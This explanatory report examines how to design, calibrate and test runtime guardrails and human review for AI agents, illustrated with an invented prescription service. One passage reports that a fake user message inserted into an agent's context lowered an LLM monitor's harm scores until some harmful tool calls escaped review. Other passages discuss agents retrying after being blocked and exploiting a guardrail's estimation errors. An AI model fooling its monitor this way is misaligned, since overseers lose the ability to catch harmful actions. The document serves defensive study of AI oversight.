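Zhang and colleagues prove that every detector that judges one case at a time has this weakness. Such a detector gives each case a single score, and different cases can get the same score. One can therefore always construct a new source of cases whose scores have exactly the same distribution as those of familiar cases. At any threshold, the detector flags the same share of both, which is no better than guessing.

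For example, suppose the invented service scores each renewal by how rare the drug is, and that drugs A, B, C and D each make up 5 per cent of renewals. A software fault then makes the agent renew D for everyone who should get any of the four. These renewals get the same score as before, so the detector raises no extra alarms. But a daily count by drug would show renewals of D rising from 500 to 2,000. The proof does not rule out such a check, because it applies only to checks on single cases.

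Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can be perfect when the same case could come from either a familiar or a new source. For example, if a patient's kidneys have begun to fail but the record has not changed, the service receives the same data it would for a healthy patient.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study whether a program can learn to detect new classes from familiar data alone. They prove that it can't in several settings, but add that some of the conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that some of these negative results no longer hold under a looser definition of learning. Roughly, the stricter definition requires one amount of data to be enough for every problem, while the looser one allows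 the amount to differ between problems. The newer result is less useful to an operator than to researchers, because an operator may not know which problem the service faces and so can't tell when it has enough data.

A detector's catch rate is therefore meaningful only for a specified kind of unfamiliar case. An operator can test how often the detector flags drugs the operator has not assessed, for example, but can't run such a test for a risk that nobody has described.

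### Unfamiliar cases and wrong decisions

Guérin and colleagues, who argue that monitors should look for errors rather than unfamiliar inputs, simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the labels of their test images. It rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. In at least half of the 18 tests with new classes, it still missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. On images the researchers had altered, for instance by blurring them, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had identified correctly.

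Those percentages depend heavily on how common new cases are. If a classifier is wrong about 5 per cent of familiar cases and all new ones, a perfect novelty detector catches 95 per cent of the classifier's errors when half the cases are new, but only 17 per cent when one case in a hundred is new. Most services probably see new cases at a rate closer to one in a hundred, so a detector that does well on a balanced benchmark may catch few of their errors.

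It is also unclear how different an input must be to count as unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9 per cent. A detector that rejected every photograph at the first step would have discarded about four correct answers for every error.

Li and colleagues add that for mild changes, such as scans from a different hospital, an operator usually wants the model to cope without raising an alarm. This aim can conflict with detecting unfamiliar cases. When the team trained a model to be unsure about a wide range of outside images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 per cent.

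Defenders of novelty detection can accept most of this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) acknowledges that a model makes errors inside the conditions it was built for, and defines the detector's task as recognising when the system has left those conditions. This is useful because an error rate from testing applies only to cases like the test cases. If the invented service has measured its error rate only on adults, it doesn't know its error rate for children, even if the model handles a particular child's renewal correctly. Guérin and colleagues themselves say that most existing detectors can look for errors without modification, provided that researchers evaluate them on errors. They also found that leaving the model's own mistakes out of the detector's reference data increased the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with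 precision unchanged at 68 per cent.

Some recent designs try to address the objections. *SCOPED* (2025) allows the operator to add a broad outside dataset for comparison, because familiar data alone is a poor basis for a detector. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a method that checks the model's internal representation instead of the input. The method discards a prediction if that representation lacks the meaningful features the model normally relies on, even if the image looks ordinary and the model's confidence is high. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose to track the gap between how an AI system was expected to behave and how it does behave, and to update risk estimates from that. But if the expectation came from a period when the system was already hurting people, the system can continue to do so while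 behaving exactly as expected.

The dispute matters less to an operator who measures what the detector adds to its other checks. The invented service could run them together for a few months and count the dangerous renewals that only the detector flagged and the harmless ones it held. If the detector alone catches almost none of the dangerous ones, the reviewers' time is better used elsewhere.

### A guardrail with several theories

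Another approach is to estimate the chance of harm while allowing for uncertainty about how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule the one member who correctly predicts harm. If the committee instead acts on the most pessimistic prediction, the true risk cannot be higher than the one it planned for.

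In practice, some theories fit the evidence better than others, and some far-fetched theory always predicts disaster. The guardrail therefore gives each theory a prior probability, which is its plausibility before any evidence. It multiplies this by how well the theory predicted the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least λ times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. It blocks an action if any theory it has kept predicts too high a chance of harm.

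Suppose the hypothetical service defines harm as a fall in blood pressure that puts the patient in hospital, and blocks any renewal with a predicted risk of harm above 5 per cent. A patient has recently changed her diet, and her city is having a heatwave.

| Theory (invented service) | Posterior | Predicted risk for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| A: only the dose and other medicines affect the drug's level | 90% | 0.1% |
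| B: something in the diet can also raise it | 8% | 30% |
| C: hot weather can also raise it | 2% | 60% |

A guardrail that averaged the predictions would get 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.7 per cent, and would pass the renewal. If λ is 0.05, the guardrail keeps theory A, and keeps B because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049. It drops C because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The highest remaining prediction is 30 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the renewal. If λ were 0.1, it would drop B too and pass the renewal.

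Bengio and colleagues prove that if λ is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory, however much evidence arrives. The true risk is then never higher than the highest prediction among the theories it keeps. The proof relies on the fact that evidence from the real world seldom counts heavily against the truth. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average, and it follows that the chance of the posterior ever falling below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, it is greater than λ. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory passes the test. ∎

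The guarantee can make the guardrail too cautious. Suppose theory B is true and had a prior of 20 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence, λ has to be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and at that level the guardrail also keeps theory C. The service would then block renewals for patients in every heatwave, although the heat does no harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simple game with 10 possible actions and 1,024 theories about their rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion, which counted as harm and ended the game. With λ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With λ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With λ in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. All the theories had equal priors, so the 95 per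 cent guarantee would require λ below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

### What the theories have to include

This guardrail can catch a known harm even when its cause is unknown. Theory B does not mention grapefruit. If a service in 1988 had kept such a theory and the evidence had left it plausible enough, the guardrail could have stopped some dangerous renewals of felodipine before anyone had identified grapefruit juice as the cause and could write a rule about it.

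But the proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. If the drug builds up in patients with a certain gene, and no theory allows for that, A, B and C may all predict a risk of 0.1 per cent for a patient who carries the gene. The guardrail would pass the renewal, and the agreement between the theories would look like strong evidence of safety. More data may not help, because with enough independent observations, belief settles on the available theories that fit the data best, and these may still be wrong about the rare patients who come to harm.

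The guardrail also cannot block a harm that nobody has specified. Developers do not have to list dangerous actions, but they do need a description of harm or a process that produces data about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave building that process to future work. In the example, harm means a fall in blood pressure. None of the three theories gives a probability for birth defects, so the guardrail would not block a drug that caused them.

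Records of harm may also fit two different theories, one predicting when patients are harmed and the other predicting when the service receives a report of harm. While the reports are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the evidence cannot favour the right one. If hospitals stop reporting admissions, the evidence starts to favour the theory about reports, under which fewer patients appear to come to harm. A small λ ensures that both theories remain under consideration until the reporting first fails, but it can't ensure this afterwards.

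The approach is still a research programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which cites the result, asks whether a "Scientist AI" could offer a safer path than AI agents. A working guardrail would probably need a neural network to estimate the posteriors and search for the cautious theories, since there are far too many theories to check one by one. The network's estimates would contain errors, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit those errors is one of the open problems Bengio and colleagues list.

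## Setting thresholds and handling flagged decisions

Classifiers and novelty detectors give each decision a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the guardrail flags it. A lower threshold catches more harmful decisions but also flags more harmless ones, and someone has to review every flagged decision. The best threshold therefore depends on how severe the harm would be, how much effort each review takes, how much time the reviewers have and how well they use it.

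### From error rates to hours of work

Suppose the invented prescription service has a guardrail with a catch rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. Of the day's 10,000 renewals, 20 are harmful, and the guardrail flags 18 of them. It also flags about 200 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so its precision is 18/218, or about 8 per cent. At five minutes each, the 218 reviews take about 18 hours, a day's work for two or three physicians.

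Precision is low because harmful renewals are rare. If r is the share of decisions that are harmful, t the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rt/(rt + (1 − r)f).

A perfect catch rate would raise precision only to about 9 per cent. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 15 per cent and save more than eight hours of work a day.

### When a review is worth its cost

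The standard rule for choosing a threshold comes from Chow (1957), who was designing a machine to recognise characters. The machine could decline to name a character, which researchers now call a reject option. Chow assigned a loss to each kind of error and to each rejection, then looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

For the invented service, let p be the probability that a renewal would cause serious harm, H the cost of that harm and c the cost of a review. Passing the renewal has an expected cost of pH. Sending it to a physician costs c, if the physician always makes the right call. The service should therefore review the renewal when pH > c, or

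p > c/H.

If a review costs 10 and a serious harm costs 50,000, the threshold is 10/50,000 = 0.0002. The average risk is 20 in 10,000, or 0.002, which is ten times higher. A guardrail that assigned every renewal the average risk would therefore send all 10,000 to a physician. A useful guardrail can identify many renewals with much less than the average risk, but the rule still requires many reviews.

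The table gives invented results for four thresholds. The last column adds the cost of reviews to the cost of harmful renewals the guardrail misses.

| Flags a day | Harmful renewals flagged | Hours of review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 4 | 500,500 |
| 218 | 18 of 20 | 18 | 102,180 |
| 1,000 | 19 of 20 | 83 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 20 of 20 | 833 | 100,000 |

Flagging 1,000 renewals costs the least overall of the four options. Going from 218 flags to 1,000 costs another 7,820 and prevents one more harm, which would have cost 50,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 also prevents one more harm, but costs another 90,000.

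The answer changes if each review also delays the patient's tablets, at an average cost to the patient of 90. The full cost of a review is then 100, the threshold rises to 0.002, and 218 flags become cheaper than 1,000. An operator who counts only the physicians' pay will therefore flag too many decisions.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a physician stops a share q of the harmful renewals she sees, a review prevents qpH of harm on average, and the threshold becomes c/(qH). With q at one half, it doubles to 0.0004. Fewer reviews are therefore worthwhile when reviewers are less reliable, although an operator might do better to find out why they miss so many harmful renewals.

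A guardrail that can also block renewals by itself needs a second threshold. If refusing a harmless renewal costs D, blocking without a review has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, which is less than the review cost c when p > 1 − c/D. If D is 200 and c is 10, the service should pass renewals with a risk below 0.0002, block those above 0.95 and send the rest to a physician.

These formulas need accurate probabilities, but a guardrail's scores are only estimates. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), concludes that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a model has estimated the probabilities from data. The survey favors measuring the catch and false-alarm rates at each possible threshold and choosing the cheapest combination, much as the table does. Estimation errors are a serious problem when the threshold is as low as 0.0002. If a renewal's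 true risk is 0.001 and the guardrail scores it at 0.0001, the error is only 0.0009, but it reverses the decision.

A single threshold also works well only if the scores are equally reliable for every kind of case. If the invented service's scores are too low for children, it could set a lower threshold for them. Hendrickx and colleagues note that separate thresholds need more data, which is a serious drawback when the service knows of only a few children who came to harm. The service could instead correct the scores so that one threshold suits everyone.

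Someone may also be able to push a score below the threshold. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which a language model scores each of an agent's tool calls out of 10 and halts any call scoring 3 or more until a person decides. When the researchers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score was below 3, so nobody would have reviewed the action.

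### When reviewers' time sets the limit

The cheapest setting in the table needs 83 hours of review a day. If the service has physicians for only 18 hours, it has to set the threshold by capacity. It can rank the renewals by expected harm, pH, and send the top 218 to a physician. This is better than ranking by probability alone when harms differ in severity, since a 1 per cent chance of death matters more than a 5 per cent chance of a rash.

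Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, study a version of this problem in which a classifier may hand over at most a fixed share of its cases. The threshold then depends on how the scores are distributed, which the operator can estimate from unlabelled cases. This suits the invented service, which has plenty of renewals but few known to be harmful.

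Setting a limit also avoids having to weigh reviews against errors on a single scale. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the two may be measured in different units, such as hours and injuries. They compare three aims: minimising the combined loss from errors and reviews, minimising the error rate on accepted cases while accepting at least a set share, and accepting as many cases as possible while keeping that error rate below a target. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, differing only in the threshold. The rule accepts a case when its expected loss is below the threshold and hands it over for review when the loss is above it.

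Review capacity is still a choice, and a service can use the cost rule to check whether it has enough. At 218 flags a day, the invented service passes the next 782 renewals in the ranking without review, and one of them is harmful. Reviewing these renewals would prevent about 64 in harm per review on average, and each review would cost 10. On these figures, the service should hire more physicians.

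Having too few reviewers also makes waits longer. If the service's physicians can handle 200 flags a day and the guardrail raises 218, the backlog grows by 18 a day. After a month it contains 540 renewals, and a new flag waits almost three days if the physicians take them in order. The service needs some spare capacity even if physicians can handle the average number of flags, because some days bring more than others.

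### Conformal risk control

An operator may prefer to promise a maximum miss rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to set a threshold that keeps the average error below a chosen level α. The method works with any model, however poor, and needs only a calibration set of labelled cases that the model did not train on.

Let λ measure how cautious the guardrail is, so that a higher λ means a lower score is enough for a flag. For each of n calibration cases, the loss Lᵢ(λ) measures how badly the guardrail does on case i. It can never exceed B, and it must not increase as the guardrail becomes more cautious. If R(λ) is the average loss over the calibration set, the method picks the smallest λ for which

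(n/(n + 1))R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term treats the next case as if it were the worst possible one.

Suppose the invented service has 99 past renewals that it knows were harmful, and wants its guardrail to miss at most 10 per cent of such renewals. The loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, so B is 1. If the guardrail misses m of the 99, the condition becomes (m + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, so m can be at most 9. The service sets its threshold at the tenth-lowest score, so that the guardrail misses only the nine renewals below it.

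To see why this works, add the next harmful renewal to the 99 and rank all 100 by score. If the new one comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, ignoring ties. The guardrail misses it only if it is among the ten lowest, and the probability of that is 10 per cent. ∎

With fewer than nine harmful renewals to calibrate on, no threshold meets the condition, so the method flags every renewal. With a poor model, the method can still meet the target for misses, but perhaps only by flagging most harmless renewals, because it doesn't limit false alarms.

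The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the service might have drawn, so the set it did draw may give a miss rate above the target. With 99 cases and a target of 10 per cent, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold will lie between about 5 and 17 per cent for 95 out of 100 such sets. A larger set reduces the spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 images of the gut to calibrate a program that outlines growths, aiming to miss 10 per cent of each growth's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

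The method cannot directly limit the total cost in the earlier table, because that cost first falls and then rises as the guardrail flags more renewals. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail completely for losses of this kind. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one calibration case has little effect on how well the chosen threshold performs. The procedure is stable if the loss only falls as the guardrail flags more renewals, but other procedures may be stable too.

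The most important assumption is that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Technically, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the service starts renewing a new class of drugs, its next harmful renewal may be unlike any of the 99 calibration cases.

When the mix of cases changes in a known way, the operator can correct for it. If the share of patients over 80 has doubled, for example, the service can give calibration cases from that age group more weight. This restores the guarantee as long as patients with the same records still face the same risk. For unknown changes, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which adds to α a term for each calibration case, measuring how much its source differs from the new case's. With α at 10 per cent and 99 calibration cases that each differ by one percentage point, the bound on the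 miss rate is 10 + 99 = 109 per cent, which guarantees nothing, even though the real miss rate may hardly have changed.

The 99 renewals also have to include the harms that matter. The service knows about these renewals because someone noticed the harm and traced it to the renewal. If nobody has connected a drug with the injuries it causes, those injuries are missing from the calibration set, and the promised 10 per cent does not cover them.

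### How often people stop a dangerous action

The calculations so far mostly assume that a reviewer will recognise a harmful decision. Anthropic tested this assumption before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a model approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. As they worked, the agent asked for permission to run commands, and partway through each session the study replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

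The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so asking a person to approve the commands it allowed would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

People also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous command. If faster testers reached 50 requests more often, part of the decline may be due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

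People were probably less careful in this setting than they would be at work. They were using a test environment, not their own code, and had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. Paid testers also have a reason to finish quickly. The 13.6 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would approve deleting their own company's database. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product and published the study to explain why it was changing the default.

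Evidence from ordinary use suggests the same, though less clearly. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so careful users would also approve most of them. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. This may mean that people read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands, or that plans need changing more often.

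Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. A model graded the sessions, which were not a random sample. They were also not randomly assigned to the two modes, so users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

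The study is better evidence about one way of using human reviewers than about human judgement in general. Each tester saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, and had to interrupt other work to judge it. In the invented service, about one flag in 12 is a harmful renewal, and reviewing flags is the physician's main task. Both differences should help the physicians catch harmful renewals, but the service would have to measure by how much. If its physicians stopped 80 per cent of the harmful renewals that reached them, the guardrail and the physicians together would stop 14 or 15 of the 20.

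### Dismissed medication alerts

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for much longer. When a clinician orders a drug, the hospital's software may show an alert about an allergy, an interaction or a high dose, and the clinician can usually override it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians overrode a median of 87 per cent of drug-interaction alerts, with a range of 49 to 96 per cent across health systems. It also describes a medical centre whose new system showed an average of 48 alerts per admission. Experts later judged 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75 per cent, and clinicians accepted it more readily.

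High override rates are dangerous if clinicians habitually click past every alert, as the Citigroup trader did with hundreds of warnings at once. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study looked at a single point in time and relied partly on self-reports, so it can't show that the extra alerts caused the difference.

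An override can also be the right decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 (59.6 per cent). In 650 of those 742 cases, the reason they selected was that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those are sensible responses if the doctors followed through, but the selected reasons don't show whether they did. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue or unsafe care, and recommends also tracking response times, override reasons and patient outcomes.

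Renewals are a special case because the patient has usually taken the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about painkillers that a patient's genes might make riskier. Clinicians were more likely to override each additional alert, perhaps because the alerts appeared for refills as well as new prescriptions, and a clinician who knows that a patient tolerates a drug has less reason to change it. The study suggests letting clinicians silence such an alert for about a year.

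The invented service could likewise silence a warning that a physician has already considered, but it should restore the warning as soon as the facts behind the physician's decision change. A patient who tolerated a painkiller for years may no longer do so once her kidneys begin to fail, and a timer would keep the warning off for the rest of the year.

### What a reviewer needs

A physician who receives only "high risk: 0.04" has to either review the case from scratch or trust the guardrail. She needs to see the proposed renewal, the reason for the flag and the supporting records, such as the last kidney test and its date. Her review, like the guardrail's check, has to draw on sources other than the agent's summary.

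Five minutes may be enough to compare two doses but not to phone a patient. If the service judges its physicians on how many flags they clear, they will tend to approve quickly, because they have to explain a refusal but not an approval. Physicians must also be able to refuse a renewal, change it or ask for a test without anyone overruling them to speed up the queue.

Zabolotnii writes these conditions into his Runtime Assurance Contract. The contract must specify the reviewer's role and qualifications, the right of veto, a deadline, limits on the queue and the person responsible for the fallback. Naming a reviewer who has no time to respond does not satisfy it. If no qualified person can answer by the deadline, the agent must defer or stop and may never treat silence as approval. The record lists "timed out" separately from "approved" and "rejected", so an auditor can count how often review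 did not take place.

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

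These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as deciding whether a person can have credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum share of harmful decisions that human reviewers must catch, or a maximum number of cases they may review per day. A company could give its reviewers a clear display, a stop button and training on automation bias, and they might still approve nearly everything. To find out whether oversight is effective, someone has to measure how many harmful decisions the reviewers stop.

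### Choosing a fallback

A flagged decision needs a fallback while it awaits review and another in case nobody responds in time. Doing nothing, often the obvious choice, has its own risks, which the operator should compare with those of the alternatives.

Suppose a patient of the hypothetical service has run out of tablets and her renewal has been flagged for review. The service can make her wait a week or send her a week's supply. If 8 per cent of flagged renewals would cause serious harm, and a week's supply carries a tenth of the risk of a full renewal, sending it would harm 0.8 per cent of such patients. Waiting is safer if a week without the drug would harm perhaps 0.1 per cent of patients, but the week's supply is safer if sudden withdrawal would harm 3 per cent.

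The right fallback also depends on why the renewal was flagged. A small supply reduces the risk from a drug that builds up slowly, but not from one that the patient is allergic to, because the first tablet can kill her. The service therefore needs a fallback for each combination of drug and reason, and a physician should approve the list in advance. When the service sends a week's supply under such a rule, it is following a physician's decision rather than approving the renewal because nobody had time to look at it.

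The fallback also has to work when many decisions need it at once. One driverless car that stops at a junction to ask for help delays the drivers behind it, but a few hundred stopping at the same time can block traffic across a city.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first escalate the decision by asking a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The car then waits for an answer. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that workers usually answer promptly, and that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

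Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo product director told city supervisors that the cars coped at first, but the difficulties grew as the outage continued into the evening.

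*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, which add up to at least 53 hours. One supervisor described fire trucks and buses stuck behind the stationary cars. A company representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The same surge delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority.

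Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Each request was reasonable on its own, since a dark junction is more dangerous than one with working lights, but a single event made hundreds of cars send requests at about the same time. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

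During the outage, Waymo suspended its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Parking was a better fallback than waiting in a traffic lane, but Waymo gave the order after the streets had filled up. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some taxis were blocking one another, so clearing the jam might require moving particular cars first. A team that answers requests in the order they arrive could spend its time on cars that are still blocked by others.

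Waymo's longer-term remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for confirmation, but its effect on safety is harder to judge because the company has not said how often a remote worker told a car not to proceed. If that almost never happened, the confirmations added delay and little safety, and dropping most of them is sensible. But if workers refused one request out of 50, the cars will need to recognise those junctions by themselves.

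The hypothetical prescription service could face a similar surge if its connection to a laboratory failed and the rule requiring a recent kidney test flagged 3,000 renewals in one morning. At 218 reviews a day, the physicians would need about two weeks to clear them. Relaxing the rule so that only 218 reach a physician would let the other roughly 2,800 through without review on a day when the service has less information than usual about its patients.

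A running count of flags for each rule would show within minutes that one rule had caused nearly all of them. One engineer could then repair the connection while the physicians started with the patients who had the fewest tablets left, as they would in any outage.

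## Testing a guardrail before relying on it

The catch and false-alarm rates in the cost calculations were invented, but the operator of a real guardrail has to measure them. A sensible order is to replay past decisions, insert known faults alongside harmless controls, and then have outsiders write tests without seeing the guardrail. After that, the operator can run the guardrail silently on live decisions, and then audit a random sample of the decisions it passes. Replays and constructed tests put no patient at risk, so the operator can use them to fix obvious problems before the guardrail affects anyone.

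### Replaying past decisions and inserting faults

In a replay, the operator runs the guardrail on stored decisions and records what it would have done. Replaying a month's renewals at the invented prescription service would show how many flags its physicians would face each day, and whether the guardrail would have stopped the renewals known to have hurt someone. The replay must use only the data the service had when it made each decision. If it includes a kidney test result that came back a week after the renewal, the guardrail will seem to catch a danger it would have missed.

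A replay can't give a catch rate, because nobody knows which of the unflagged renewals did harm. It also can't show what an agent would have done after a block. *OSGuard*'s agent, for example, proposes something else when the guardrail withholds approval. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) shows why an error rate per proposal is then the wrong measure. If a guardrail wrongly passes each harmful proposal with probability α, independently of the others, and the agent makes n such proposals, the probability that at least one gets through is

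1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

If a guardrail misses 10 per cent of harmful proposals (α) and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five harmful proposals gets through is 41 per cent. If the agent can retry, the operator should also test whole tasks in an isolated copy of the system, with blocking switched on, and count the tasks in which any harmful action gets through.

To measure a guardrail's catch rate, the operator needs cases with known answers. A tester can take an ordinary prescription renewal and insert one fault, such as a dose ten times too high. The tester also prepares a matched control with a similar but harmless change, such as half as many tablets at twice the strength. Without controls, a guardrail that flagged every altered record would get a perfect score.

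The catch rate from such a test depends on the tester's choice of faults. If tenfold doses make up half of the inserted faults but one in a hundred real errors, a guardrail that catches only tenfold doses will score 50 per cent in the test and 1 per cent in use. A large number of cases can also mislead. Zabolotnii originally reported 280 cases for his coding-agent guardrail, but an internal review found that most were near-copies of one another. He replaced them with 174 cases, each with a different mechanism.

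### Tests written by outsiders

People who build a guardrail tend to test it for the faults they had in mind when they built it, and outsiders may think of others. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* describes an outside test of hospital prescribing software in the United States. Researchers at two institutions designed it, and the Leapfrog Group, a patient-safety organisation, includes it in an annual survey of hospitals. The test uses orders for simulated patients to check which dangerous orders trigger an alert. According to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, the designers drew the orders from real incidents in which a preventable drug event seriously harmed or killed a patient. The test therefore concentrates on severe harms, but only those that someone has already traced to a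 drug order.

Outsiders should test the guardrail as installed. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* applied the Leapfrog test to one vendor's drug-checking product, both with all its factory settings enabled and as hospitals had set it up. A hospital that has switched off some alerts can't rely on the product's score with all factory settings enabled.

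Zabolotnii's two test sets show how much it can matter who writes the tests. On the 174 cases he wrote himself, the final guardrail let through none of the 87 faults, but he had used those cases to improve it. He then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write 124 new cases, 79 with faults and 45 without. Codex received the written policy and a public description of the guardrail's three checks, but not the guardrail, the earlier cases or any results. On the new cases, the guardrail stopped only 1 of the 45 harmless ones, but it let through 35 of the 79 faults.

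Zabolotnii then examined the 35 to find out which were real failures of the guardrail:

| | Faults in the set | Faults passed |
|---|---|---|
| As Codex wrote them | 79 | 35 |
| Dummy data that the guardrail ignores by design | −11 | −11 |
| Faults outside what the guardrail is meant to check | −6 | −6 |
| Errors in the test set-up | 0 | −2 |
| Remaining | 62 | 16 |

The two cases with set-up errors stay in the total because the guardrail stopped both once the errors were corrected. That leaves 16 of 62 cases, or 26 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 17 to 38 per cent.

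The lower figure is reasonable for judging whether the checks do their intended job. But an operator with no other check would want to count the six faults outside the guardrail's remit, since they would still do damage. The miss rate would then be 22 of 68, or 32 per cent. Zabolotnii also adjudicated only the faults that got past the guardrail. If some of the faults it stopped were also dummy data or outside its remit, removing them would raise the miss rate. He built the guardrail and made these judgements himself, with help from an AI coding assistant, so an independent adjudicator would have been better.

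The study has other limits. All the cases are artificial and involve only changes to computer files. Neither set is a random sample of the faults that real coding agents produce, so the interval does not estimate the miss rate in real use. Zabolotnii has not released the guardrail, so nobody else can rerun the test. Codex also knew the policy and the purpose of each check, so its cases provide little evidence about harms the policy leaves out.

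Despite these limits, the difference between 0 and 26 per cent is good evidence that a perfect score on the builder's own test cases means little, no matter how the guardrail combines its checks.

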